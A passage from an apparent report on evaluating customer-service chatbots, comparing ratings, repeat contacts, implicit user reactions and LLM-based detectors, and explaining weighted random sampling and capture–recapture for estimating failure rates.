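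If that is right, an operator that treated every low-rated AI chat as a wrong answer would rewrite help pages that were already correct. But the evidence that the problems were solved is not conclusive. The group contains only AI chats with no detected trouble, while the matched human chats include some that later became difficult, so the AI chats should have had fewer repeat contacts. They had about as many, which could mean that the AI solved slightly fewer of the easy problems.

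The two measures also cover different sets of customers, because repeat contacts were tracked for all 7,748 chats in this comparison but customers rated only 1,208. The averages don't show whether the customers who gave low ratings were the ones who came back. An operator with both records can check this by comparing the repeat-contact rates of one-star and five-star chats that the bot finished alone. If the rates are similar, tone or speed is a more likely cause of the low ratings than wrong answers.

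### Emotional escalations and early takeovers

Emotional escalations were rated 0.928 points lower than matched human chats, and their rate of repeat contacts was 6 percentage points higher. These chats are a good place for an operator to start looking for serious failures, though they made up less than a tenth of the AI's chats.

After taking over in an emotional escalation, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical one, and a language model judged them less active in seeking information and offering solutions. The researchers suggest that workers gave up on customers who seemed too upset to win back. But emotional escalations also tended to come late, so there may have been less left to say. The poor outcome reflects the AI's replies, the late transfer and the worker's response, and neither the rating nor the repeat contact separates their effects.

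Customers also left ratings more often in this part of the study, for 23% of the emotional escalations and their matched chats, compared with 15% to 17% of chats in the other three comparisons. If frustrated customers account for the difference, they are overrepresented in the average rating. The researchers found similar response rates for treated and control workers overall, but eligible chats are too small a share of the total for that check to reveal a change in their response rate.

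Workers who took over on their own initiative usually did so earlier. Ratings were still 0.524 points lower, but repeat contacts may have fallen, with an interval ranging from a 6.9-point decrease to a 0.5-point increase. The researchers take this as a sign that early intervention limits the damage. Another possible explanation is that workers chose chats they thought they could still save.

### Other deployments with ratings and outcomes

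An earlier Alibaba experiment, involving some of the same researchers, had a different combination of results. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a test from January and February 2024 in which the AI suggested a diagnosis and a solution to human workers and never wrote to customers directly. The workers could send, edit or ignore the text. The experiment covered 5,940 workers and 2.56 million chats, about 15% of which were rated.

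Access to the suggestions raised the average rating by 0.042 points, while the rate of repeat contact within three days did not change. The margin of error on that rate was about 0.4 percentage points, so this is much stronger evidence of no change than the August experiment provides. The researchers point out that company rules still determined what workers could offer. The AI helped workers reply faster, which customers liked, but it did not let them give refunds the rules did not allow.

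*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day test at T-Tech in which the outcome improved but the rating did not. T-Tech randomly assigned customers to a new AI agent that answers questions about referral bonuses or to an older bot that followed fixed scenarios, with about 17,600 conversations for each.

| Measure | Old bot | New agent |
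|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction score | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Customers who answered the survey | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Conversations with an error, according to reviewers | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Conversations closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Conversations in which the customer asked for a person | 11.8% | 11.7% |

The difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant. But reviewers who didn't know which system they were judging found far fewer errors in the new agent's conversations, and fewer customers contacted support again within two days. The survey alone would have given T-Tech no reason to replace the old bot.

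Human staff may explain part of the gap, since they finished about 37% of the old bot's conversations but only 19% of the new agent's. If customers rated the whole conversation, staff contributed more to the old bot's score than to the new agent's. Requests for a person hardly changed, so the fall in handoffs came mostly from transfers that customers had not asked for.

Gupta and colleagues report live tests of five support bots at Nubank. The survey score rose in all five tests and self-service rose in four, but the sizes of the gains were only loosely related. The debt-management bot gained 40 points on the survey and 2.9 on self-service, while the credit-limit bot gained 4.5 on the survey and 7.5 on self-service.

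Within a single product, ratings do provide some information about outcomes. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examines about 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through recipes and home repairs. Users who never started a task gave an average rating of 3.05, compared with 3.84 for those who started one and 4.17 for those who finished. Users who liked the assistant may have been more willing to finish, so success may not explain the whole difference. Outside annotators agreed fairly well with one another about conversation quality (kappa 0.59) but much less with the users (0.22).

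This is compatible with the Alibaba and T-Tech results. People whose problems are solved tend to give higher ratings than people whose problems are not. But a new version can change the tone, the speed, or the share of chats that a person finishes, which can shift everyone's ratings even if it doesn't solve more problems. Ratings are therefore safer for choosing which of one version's conversations to review than for deciding which version solves more problems.

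### How well repeat contact measures resolution

Unlike a rating, repeat contact doesn't depend on customers' willingness to fill in a survey, and an operator can calculate it for every conversation. It is still an imperfect measure of whether a problem was solved.

Some repeat contacts follow a correct answer. A customer who hears that her refund will take five days may ask again on day three, and one whose request the company rightly refused may try again with someone else. It would therefore be a mistake to count every repeat contact at Taobao, where the rate was 43%, as a failure. A count of repeat contacts also leaves out customers who still have the problem but telephone instead or, like the headphones customer, come back only after the period has ended.

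The choice of period can change the result, as T-Tech's figures show.

| Repeat contact within | Old bot | New agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% | −3.7 points |
| 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | −5.2 points |
| Five days | 42.7% | 39.8% | −2.9 points |

The new agent's lead shrank by almost half between the second and fifth days. In that time, another 10.9% of its conversations led to a first repeat contact, compared with 8.6% for the old bot. Some customers had apparently only delayed coming back. An operator that measured only the first 48 hours would have overestimated the improvement.

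Counting repeat contacts over a very short period can help locate their cause. In the earlier Alibaba experiment, the workers with the best past ratings did worse with the AI, and their repeat contacts rose. Ni and colleagues found that the increase came mainly within ten minutes of the chat's end. These workers had also begun spending more time in other customers' chats and replying more slowly, so customers may have come back because the worker's attention had lapsed. A return after four days would more often suggest that a promised refund or delivery had not arrived. Operators can keep this information by storing the time of each repeat contact, not just whether one occurred.

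## Signals users give without being asked to rate

A repeat contact may come days after a chat, but many users react to a bad answer in their next message by asking again, correcting the bot, or complaining. Others leave without replying. This implicit feedback is already in the log and requires no extra effort from the user. It is hard to interpret, though, because a user whose problem is solved and one who has given up may write much the same thing.

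### Five ways of reacting to an answer

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted users' reactions into five types. One of the three researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and left out those that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations, with 101 instances in all.

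| Reaction | What the user does | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | Makes the same request again, as if the reply had not come | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for something the reply should have contained, or doubts it | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Correcting | Points out the error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
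| Complaining | Points out the error and adds nothing | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Thanking or praising | Confirms that the reply was good | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Few of the instances were positive. The researchers suggest that correcting a model helps users get what they want, while thanking it has no practical benefit. A bot's logs can therefore contain far more complaints than thanks even when most of its users are satisfied.

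Estimates of how often feedback occurs depend heavily on which conversations are sampled. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, which uses the same five types, found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. But about two thirds of its 109 hand-labelled conversations came from the set that the 2024 study had already found to contain feedback.

Both teams also used a language model to find feedback, because a million chats are too many to read by hand. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues described the five types to Mixtral, an open model, and asked it to quote the relevant passages. It returned 134, of which 58 matched passages that the human reader had marked. Its precision was 43% and its recall 58% for finding feedback, not for finding failures. It named the right type for only 38 of the 101 instances, but it never confused praise with criticism. Some of its errors were debatable.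 One user asked a chatbot how its model worked, got an answer, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the human reader considered it a new question.

The later study used GPT-4o-mini, prompted with worked examples, to label every user message after the first. The model's precision was 61% and its recall 36%. Two people doing the same task agreed fairly well (kappa 0.70), so the task is feasible. Newer models probably do better, but an operator should still label a few hundred of its own messages by hand before relying on a model's counts.

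### Rules for repeats, skimming and leaving

Hong and colleagues used a method that needs fewer resources in UXBench, their test set from a Chinese assistant. Fixed rules search the log for possible signs of dissatisfaction, and a language model then checks the matches. The rules find possible complaints and dismissals by looking for set phrases, and possible repeats and rephrasings by looking for messages worded much like the user's previous one.

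The rule for skimming uses reading speed. It flags a reply if

time until the user's next message ÷ length of the reply < 0.15, and the time is under 30 seconds.

One rule counts a reply as skimmed if the user answers within 0.15 seconds per character, up to a limit of 30 seconds. The limit is 15 seconds for a 100-character reply and stays at 30 seconds for anything over 200 characters. Replies in the test set averaged about 800 characters, so in practice the rule mostly flags any message sent within half a minute. The researchers set the limits by looking at quick responses that came just before a user clicked dislike. The limits will also catch a customer who finds "30 days" in the first line of a reply about returns and immediately asks whether she needs her receipt.

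Leaving is the most ambiguous reaction. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for tracing dissatisfaction with AI agents to its causes, treats an abrupt departure as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction, like a thumbs-down. Intercom, as described earlier, counts a customer who leaves without asking for more help as an assumed resolution. Two operators using these rules could therefore record opposite results for the same silent customer.

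The last exchange before a user leaves can help show whether the conversation failed. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of the conversations ended right after the assistant made a poor attempt to recover. Leaving at that point is much stronger evidence of failure than leaving after "Ok thanks", though "Ok thanks" can also follow a wrong answer, as it did with the headphones customer.

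An operator also has to decide how to combine signals. *TRACE* multiplies each signal's weight by the detector's confidence in it and keeps the highest result. Explicit signals have a weight of 1. Implicit ones, such as rephrasing, negative language or a sudden change of subject, have a weight of 0.8 or 0.5. The system analyses the session further if the result reaches 0.7 or there is any explicit signal. A signal with a weight of 0.8 needs a confidence of at least 87.5%. Signals with a weight of 0.5 can never reach the threshold, however many there are, because the system doesn't add them up. This reduces false alarms but misses users who show mild irritation in every message.

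### The tone of developers' messages

*Reading Between the Lines*, a Google study, looked at tone instead of types of reaction. Gemini 1.5 Flash classified each message from the study's 372 developers into one of five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and the study treated the result as a judgement on the assistant's previous reply. It excluded the first message of each conversation, which has no reply to react to, leaving about 83% of turns.

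The model tended to wrongly classify pasted error messages as angry. Whenever a message was rated negative, the researchers had a model separate the developer's own words from the error log, then rated only those words.

Users' tone was negative in about 7% of all turns and positive in 1%. Only 0.6% of turns had ratings, so the team had more than 13 times as many replies to look at from tone as from ratings. Tone was extremely negative (e.g. "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!") in about 0.2% of turns and extremely positive in 0.03%.

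Two of the researchers checked the labels by reading 50 messages from each category in context. The model's label matched their final label in 75% of cases (85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral and 69% for positive). The sample had as many messages from rare categories as from common ones, so the 75% does not measure accuracy in ordinary traffic.

Developers gave a thumbs rating to about 200 turns, but only 32 of those turns also had a message with a positive or negative tone. After the rest, developers wrote something neutral or nothing at all. An operator that replaced its rating buttons with tone analysis would therefore lose most of the feedback it now gets from the buttons. Where both measures were available, their correlation was about 0.5, but 32 turns are too few to show how closely they are related.

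The researchers also compared each developer's average tone over four weeks with whether that person used the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. Developers may keep using a tool that annoys them because their job requires it, or stop using one they like because a project has ended.

Conversations with a negative tone were also longer, at about ten turns compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. Problems may prolong a conversation, but a long conversation also gives a developer more chances to sound annoyed. The researchers recommend using tone alongside other measures to filter for conversations worth reading.

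### Six negative signals, and how well models predict them

UXBench shows how much the choice of signal matters. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues counted six signs of dissatisfaction.

| Signal | Instances | For each dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | 10,337 | 159 |
| Rephrased question | 4,773 | 73 |
| Skimmed reply | 756 | 12 |
| Complaint | 199 | 3 |
| Dismissal | 187 | 3 |
| Dislike button | 65 | 1 |

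Repeats and rephrasings make up 93% of the total and are easy to misread. Someone who pastes in ten paragraphs one at a time, each with the instruction "translate this into English", sends ten similar messages without having any complaint. A small change to the similarity threshold for counting a message as a repeat or rephrasing could add or remove thousands of instances. Operators should therefore track each signal separately, because a combined total would mostly reflect that threshold.

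If language models could tell from a reply how its user would react, operators would need fewer signals from users. Hong and colleagues tested this on 1,000 replies that users had received well and 1,000 that they had received badly. Each of 26 models was given the conversation up to the reply and had to predict the user's reaction, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

| Model | All replies | Good replies recognised | Bad replies recognised |
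|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2% | 92.7% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 91.6% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Model trained on user feedback | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

All 26 models rated replies too generously. DeepSeek V3 was the most generous and approved of nearly everything. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 label the likely cause of each bad reaction, and it chose long-windedness for 34% of the bad replies, an unfinished task for 25% and a factual error for 11%. Models may be better at spotting a false statement than at noticing that a user has lost patience. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on bad replies from 50.3% to 61.5%.

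The last row of the table shows a model the researchers trained on about 17,000 replies with real feedback. It recognised the most bad replies, so the skill can be learned from data. However, it beat the best untrained model by only two points overall, and it also rejected more good replies.

People also found the task hard. Three customer-service professionals each judged 50 replies and were right 66%, 74% and 68% of the time, though they recognised 72% to 76% of the bad ones. Some reactions evidently depend on things the conversation doesn't contain, such as what the user already knew or how rushed she was.

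The scores also look better than they would in use, because half of the test replies were bad. Suppose 100 of a bot's 1,000 replies disappoint users. At the rates in the table, Claude Opus 4.7 would flag 62 of those 100, along with 98 of the other 900, so only 39% of its flags would be right. The test dates from June 2026, and later models may do better.

### Dissatisfaction that the next message does not show

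Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested how well users' own words reveal dissatisfaction. They used 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The task was to identify the user messages that came straight after such a reply, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages.

The researchers scored each method by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision as it flags more and more messages. Random flagging would score 17.8%. Given only the user's next message, the best method, a small language model trained for the task, scored 33.1%, and GPT-5.1 scored about 26%. The trained model did almost as well (32.0%) when it was given only the assistant's reply instead.

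These results are much weaker than the 75% agreement in the Google study because the studies used different standards. Google compared its labels with those of people who had read the same messages, while Saito and colleagues compared theirs with what the users had reported. A model can agree with a reader that a message sounds neutral even when both are wrong about the person who wrote it.

Programs can detect more hidden dissatisfaction when they also look at the user's previous message. One method, which searches for unusual messages, scored 20.0% using only the latest message and 32.8% using the latest two. The earlier message helped with replies too short to interpret alone. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". It also helped when users abruptly changed style, as when one asked how to uninstall a program and then wrote "Isnt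 there other way to delete it". The method missed a user who wrote "10 more" and then "5 more", because the style had not changed.

The cues may also differ by language. In the Polish and Japanese conversations, the previous message gave little or no help in identifying dissatisfaction, and one Japanese user who restated a request had not marked the reply as dissatisfying. There were only 20 dissatisfied messages in Polish and 50 in Japanese, so these differences could be due to chance. An operator with customers in several countries still has reason to check its rules in each language.

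### Is the feedback too noisy to use?

Researchers disagree about whether such feedback is good enough to act on. The case against it comes mainly from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. The study took exchanges in which a user had criticised a reply, 1,000 from each of two public collections, and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new replies to each request. The model saw the request, the old reply and the criticism when writing one, and only the request when writing the other. A reward model, a program trained to score replies, then chose between them. The table gives the results for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

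| Comparison | Preferred when the scorer saw the criticism | Preferred when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch, against the old reply | 81% | 86% |
| Written with the criticism, against the old reply | 89% | 61% |
| Written with the criticism, against written from scratch | 48% | 19% |

The 19% figure is less damaging than it looks, because a scorer that hasn't been shown a user's request for a shorter answer may rate the shorter answer as thin. But even when the scorer was shown the user's criticism, replies that drew on it did no better than replies written from scratch.

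The researchers trained two small models on the new replies, with mixed results. Replies written with the criticism made better training material than fresh ones in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions. They made worse material in all four comparisons on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed. The researchers suggest that learning to guess users' unspoken wishes may distract a model from explicit instructions.

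The same study supports one use of negative feedback, however. Fewer than 3% of the criticized replies in these collections were refusals, so users seldom complained because the model had refused to help. The share may be very different for a customer-service bot that enforces a returns policy.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer contrary evidence in *WildReward*. They extracted 186,000 instances of feedback from WildChat, the other public collection, and used them to train a reward model. The model matched or outperformed conventional reward models, and it improved as the number of different users grew. Training over many users can average out individual quirks, which an operator can't do when building a test from one complaint.

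### The reply of September 2026

Don-Yehiya and colleagues responded to the criticism in September 2026, arguing that the problem was the scoring. In their experiments, described earlier, models revised faulty answers with and without a user's comment. With the comment, the revisions fixed 9 to 35 percentage points more of the planted faults and 19 to 27 points more of the problems in real complaints.

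The researchers also varied how much information the comment gave. With a full correction, the share of planted faults that were fixed rose by about 9 to 32 percentage points. The increase was about 6 to 17 points when the comment named the problem without giving the solution, and about 3 to 10 points when it only called the answer wrong. Calling an answer wrong gives a model about as much information as a thumbs-down, so the difference between that and a full correction suggests how much information is lost when users can only click a button.

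LLM judges mostly didn't reward the improvement. The table shows which revision a stronger judge preferred over all cases.

| Faults | Model that revised the answer | Preferred the revision with the comment | Preferred the one without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Large | 27.2% | 37.8% | 35.0% |
| Planted | Small | 51.2% | 34.3% | 14.5% |
| From real complaints | Large | 32.5% | 55.4% | 12.1% |
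| From real complaints | Small | 35.0% | 51.8% | 13.2% |

A preference for the revision without the comment isn't always a mistake, since both revisions may have fixed the fault and the preferred one may be better written. But the judge also did badly when only the revision with the comment had fixed the fault. For the large model's planted faults, it chose the right revision in 54.6% of these cases.

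This is partly because the judge and the model that revised the answers miss similar faults. When the large model judged pairs of answers written by the small one, it was right 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the fault without help, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed the comment.

Writing style explains much of the rest. Without a comment, the large model made more changes to tone, length and layout, and the judge seems to favour these changes. In a further test, the researchers took answers that still had the fault and revised them again, either with the comment or without it. The judge preferred the answers revised without the comment by 57.3% to 28.9%. In the 123 cases where only the revision with the comment fixed the fault, the judge chose the fixed answer just 34.2% of the time.

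Yet when the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only by a planted fault, it chose the original in about 97% to 99% of cases. Even if all its errors in that test had fallen on the 205 hard cases behind the 54.6% figure, it would have been right in more than three quarters of them. So when the answers also differed in style, the judge missed faults that it could often detect otherwise. A grader that checks one stated fact should be less prone to this problem than one that chooses the better of two long answers.

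The low agreement with human annotators on real complaints (kappa 0.24) and the small share of complaints that apply to other users (47.9%), both mentioned above, weaken the reply. The automatic check for whether a revision had fixed the problem also tests only whether the revision did what the user wanted, so a model that obeys a mistaken user passes. The experiment used Gemini models to plant the faults and judge the answers, and the large model that revised the answers was also a Gemini model. In a small trial with GPT-OSS-20B revising the answers, the judge chose the fixed answer 95.2% of the time, so how often it misses a fix depends heavily on which model's answers it is judging. The paper also gives two different figures for how often the small model fixed planted faults unaided, 42.7% and 49.2%.

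The two studies also set up the comparison differently. In the earlier one, the model without the criticism wrote its reply from scratch, while the other was given the old, often poor reply and may have kept some of its weaknesses. In the later one, both revisions started from the same faulty answer, so it better isolates what a comment contributes, though it doesn't overturn the earlier finding that a stronger model can often do as well by ignoring the old reply.

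The dispute matters less for evaluation than for training, because a complaint only has to lead a reviewer to a fault they can confirm, not automatically produce a better answer. The planted-fault results, the most reliable in either study, suggest that users' comments can point to faults that models miss.

### Which reactions are clear verdicts

Thanks and silence are harder to interpret than complaints. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a small AI agent that worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that appeared successful. A separate model classified the attempts using only the user's request and reaction, without seeing what the agent had done. The final version of this model first determined whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good or bad.

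| Reaction | Clear verdict? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | Yes | Exactly right |
| "Ok, that works" | Yes | Acceptable |
| "Great, now can you also..." | Yes | Acceptable |
| "I said size 9" | Yes | One part wrong |
| "No, that's not what I asked", or the same request again | Yes | Wrong |
| "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" | No | None |
| "I guess that'll do", "hmm" or silence | No | None |
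| A new request without comment | No | None |

The first question matters because polite people thank a bot for its effort. An earlier version without that question mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 1.0% for the final version. However, the final version also recognised fewer real approvals, 59% of plain acceptances instead of 70%. The larger, 32-billion-parameter model that supplied the training labels also had trouble with politeness, mistaking half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones for approval.

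In Kongsilp's simulated shop, when the earlier version chose the training examples, mistakes of this kind led three of five agents to train on polite give-ups on the first night and almost stop completing purchases. The improvement from 15.8% to 1.0% may be smaller with real customers, because all the users were simulated and the final version's instructions included an example very close to one of those give-ups.

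A second experiment used a customer-service simulation in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. The reader of reactions interpreted the customers correctly, but of the 444 conversations it accepted across two sizes of agent, 89 (20%) had succeeded. In the others, customers had sincerely thanked an agent that had used the wrong payment method, broken a rule or missed a detail. The headphones customer likewise thanked the shop's bot for a return period that did not exist.

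How well thanks indicated success also varied by subject. In a check before any training, the reader found approval after 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. In airline conversations, it found approval after 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures. On some airline tasks the right answer was to refuse the customer's request, and few customers would thank an agent for that. An operator who used thanks to choose good examples of airline support would have picked mostly failed conversations.

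## Calculating what each signal is worth

An operator that can review only a few hundred conversations a month has to decide which ones to read. The best choice depends on whether it wants to find serious failures, measure how often the bot fails, or both. An invented example shows how to make that choice.

A bot has 100,000 conversations in a month. Of these, 5,000 are failures, and 200 of the failures are serious, meaning they cost a customer real money or expose private data. Users click thumbs-down in 340 conversations, and 295 conversations lead to an escalation. Reviewers read all of these records and make no mistakes.

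| | Thumbs-down | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | 340 | 295 |
| Sound conversations among them | 190 | 95 |
| Failures among them | 150 | 200 |
| Serious failures among them | 6 | 80 |
| Precision | 150 / 340 = 44% | 200 / 295 = 68% |
| Recall | 150 / 5,000 = 3% | 200 / 5,000 = 4% |
| Recall of serious failures | 6 / 200 = 3% | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| Serious failures per 100 records reviewed | 1.8 | 27 |

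Escalations have moderately better precision and recall than thumbs-downs, and they are 15 times better for finding serious failures. Reviewers who picked conversations at random would find one serious failure in every 500. They would have to read about 3,000 conversations to find as many serious failures as the thumbs-downs contain, and 40,000 to find as many as the escalations contain.

### What the gap depends on

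The number of serious failures per record is the channel's precision multiplied by the share of its failures that are serious. Escalations have 1.5 times the precision of thumbs-downs, but their failures are ten times as likely to be serious (40% against 4%). Most of the gap therefore comes from the assumption that 40% of serious failures escalate, compared with 2.5% of other failures. Users click thumbs-down on 3% of each kind. If another team already handled the serious failures, thumbs-downs would be slightly better, with 42 other failures per 100 records against 41 for escalations.

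The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Serious failures per 100 thumbs-downs | Serious failures per 100 escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.8 | 27 |
| Serious failures escalate as rarely as others (2.5%) | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Only 1% of serious failures escalate | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Users click thumbs-down on 70% of serious failures | 30 | 27 |
| 8% of all conversations escalate, with the same 200 failures among them | 1.8 | 1.0 |

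Thumbs-downs are worth more than escalations in the last three rows, and each of those cases could occur in a real product. Serious failures may rarely lead to escalations if the person harmed isn't in the chat, as when a bot gives one customer another customer's address. Users may click thumbs-down on most serious failures if the failures are immediately obvious, like the crashed apps at Rork. The 8% figure is close to the handoff rate in Airbnb's live test. An operator with that many handoffs should first exclude those that company policy required.

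Review time matters less here than what the operator can do about a failure. An escalated case may take longer to read because it comes with screenshots and a ticket history, but in the original example it would have to take 15 times as long to cancel its advantage. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the priority of a case should depend on its impact, the effort needed to review it and whether anyone can act on it, as well as the chance that the answer is wrong. Support staff have already helped many of the customers who escalated, so a reviewer may do more good by finding a fault that is still misleading people.

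### What a random sample can measure

Neither channel can show how often the bot fails. Suppose six failures have both a thumbs-down and an escalation. The two channels then contain 344 different failures, or 0.34% of all conversations, while the true rate is 5%. For this reason, *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents in production, treats its count of confirmed bad cases as a lower bound on the defect rate. It also ignores cases in which the review failed or was inconclusive, so that evaluator errors aren't counted as good agent behavior.

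A random sample of 300 from all 100,000 conversations would contain about 15 failures. The estimate is then 5%, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 300) = 2.5 percentage points.

| Conversations reviewed | Expected failures | Margin of error | Chance of seeing any serious failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | ±4.3 points | 18% |
| 300 | 15 | ±2.5 points | 45% |
| 1,200 | 60 | ±1.2 points | 91% |
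| 5,000 | 250 | ±0.6 points | Over 99% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews. Comparing two versions takes even more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 4%, the operator would need to review about 6,700 conversations from each version.

A sample of 300 conversations gives very little information about serious failures, because there is an 88% chance that it contains none or only one. If it contains none, the formula above gives a misleading margin of zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tests many ways of calculating intervals for small AI evaluations and recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results. With no serious failures in 300 conversations, that interval runs from 0 to 1.3%, so the month could still contain more than 1,200 serious failures.

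### Adding a random sample to the escalations

The operator can find serious failures and estimate the failure rate in the same month. Reviewers read all 295 escalations, plus a random 500 of the other 99,705 conversations. They find 200 failures among the escalations and, in a typical month, 24 in the random sample.

Dividing the 224 failures by the 795 conversations reviewed would give a failure rate of 28%, because escalations make up 37% of the reviews but only 0.3% of the traffic. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each reviewed case as 1 divided by its chance of review. Every escalation was certain to be reviewed, so it counts once. Each of the other conversations had a chance of 500 in 99,705, so a failure among them counts as 199.4 failures:

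200 × 1 + 24 × 199.4 ≈ 4,990.

The estimated failure rate is 4.99%, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

*RealCompanion* (2026), a test set made from long-running real conversations, keeps a random sample separate from a second sample enriched with the cases its makers wanted to study. It calculates every rate that describes the traffic from the random sample alone, because the enriched sample would skew the results. An operator that hasn't recorded each conversation's chance of review should do the same.

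Reviewing the escalations does little to improve the overall estimate. A random sample of 795 would have a smaller margin, 1.5 points, but would contain only one or two serious failures instead of 80. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show how much the split of checks between groups can matter. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by how confident the model said it was, then estimated its overall accuracy from 200 checked answers. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from each group, but 2.5 when they checked more from the larger groups. The groups were very unequal in size, so checking equal numbers put many of the checks in a small part of the data.

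The weighted estimate of serious failures is also unstable. The random 500 will contain, on average, 0.6 of the 120 serious failures outside the escalations. In more than half of months, reviewers will find none and estimate the total at 80. In a third of months, they will find one and estimate 279. Over many months these estimates average out to the true figure of 200, but a single month's estimate is nearly useless.

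The operator can improve on this by giving risky conversations a higher chance of review. Suppose a filter picks out 5,000 of the remaining conversations, all about refunds or account access, and these contain 100 of the 120 serious failures. If half of the 500 reviews go to this group, reviewers can expect to find five of its serious failures, each of which counts as only 20. The filter can be crude, since the weights correct for uneven selection, but every conversation must have some chance of review. If the operator never reviews chats in Polish, weighting cannot account for the failures in them.

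Pinterest has used this method daily for over a year to measure what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that an item's chance of selection rises with its views and a model's risk score, and that a small constant keeps this chance above zero for every item. A language model labels the selected items, and the team weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. The team never uses the risk score as a label, so a worse scoring model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The measured rate correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. This is one company's experience with harmful content, which some users seek out and don't report, but it is a good reason not to assume that failures have fallen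 because complaints have.

In *Active Measurement*, Hamilton, Lai and colleagues (2025) also retrain the scoring model on each new batch of human labels, so that it gets better at selecting what people should check next.

### Estimating missed failures from the overlap of two channels

Operators who have no random sample but do have two channels can use capture–recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If few do, the lake must hold many more fish than either catch.

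In the example, 200 failures escalated, and six of them also had a thumbs-down. If escalated failures are as likely to get a thumbs-down as any others, users click thumbs-down on 6 in 200 failures, or 3%. The 150 failures with a thumbs-down are then 3% of the total:

150 × 200 / 6 = 5,000.

The answer is correct, but it depends heavily on the overlap, which is small. If the overlap had happened to be three, the estimate would have been 10,000, and if it had been ten, the estimate would have been 3,000. A common variant by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds one to each count, which reduces the bias from small overlaps and still gives an answer when there is no overlap. It gives about 4,335 here.

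*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for the method. Appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other, records must be matched correctly, every case must have the same chance of being recorded, and no cases may enter or leave the population during the count. Chat data can easily violate the first three conditions. In every row of the table below, the bot has 5,000 failures, of which 150 received a thumbs-down and 200 were escalated.

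| Failures in both channels | Estimated total | What could cause this overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,000 | Users who reach a person don't bother to rate the bot |
| 6 | 5,000 | The two channels are independent |
| 12 | 2,500 | Users can't notice half of the failures |
| 30 | 1,000 | The same angry users do both |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since a user annoyed enough to click thumbs-down is also more likely to ask for a person. In that case, an operator that assumed the channels were independent would estimate that its bot failed 1% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. The third row's estimate misses failures that users can't notice, even when the channels are otherwise independent.

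The product's design can also create the overlap. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied what happens when one source refers people to another, using lists of people in England with problem drug use from treatment services, arrests and probation. The lists contained 192,551 people, but some were in treatment only because the police or probation service had sent them there. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000, and the data alone could not show which was right.

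A bot that offers a human agent after every thumbs-down makes the same kind of referral. If 24 more of the users who clicked thumbs-down on a failure accept the offer, the overlap rises from 6 to 30 and the number of escalated failures from 200 to 224. The estimate then drops to 150 × 224 / 30 = 1,120, even though the bot fails as often as before.

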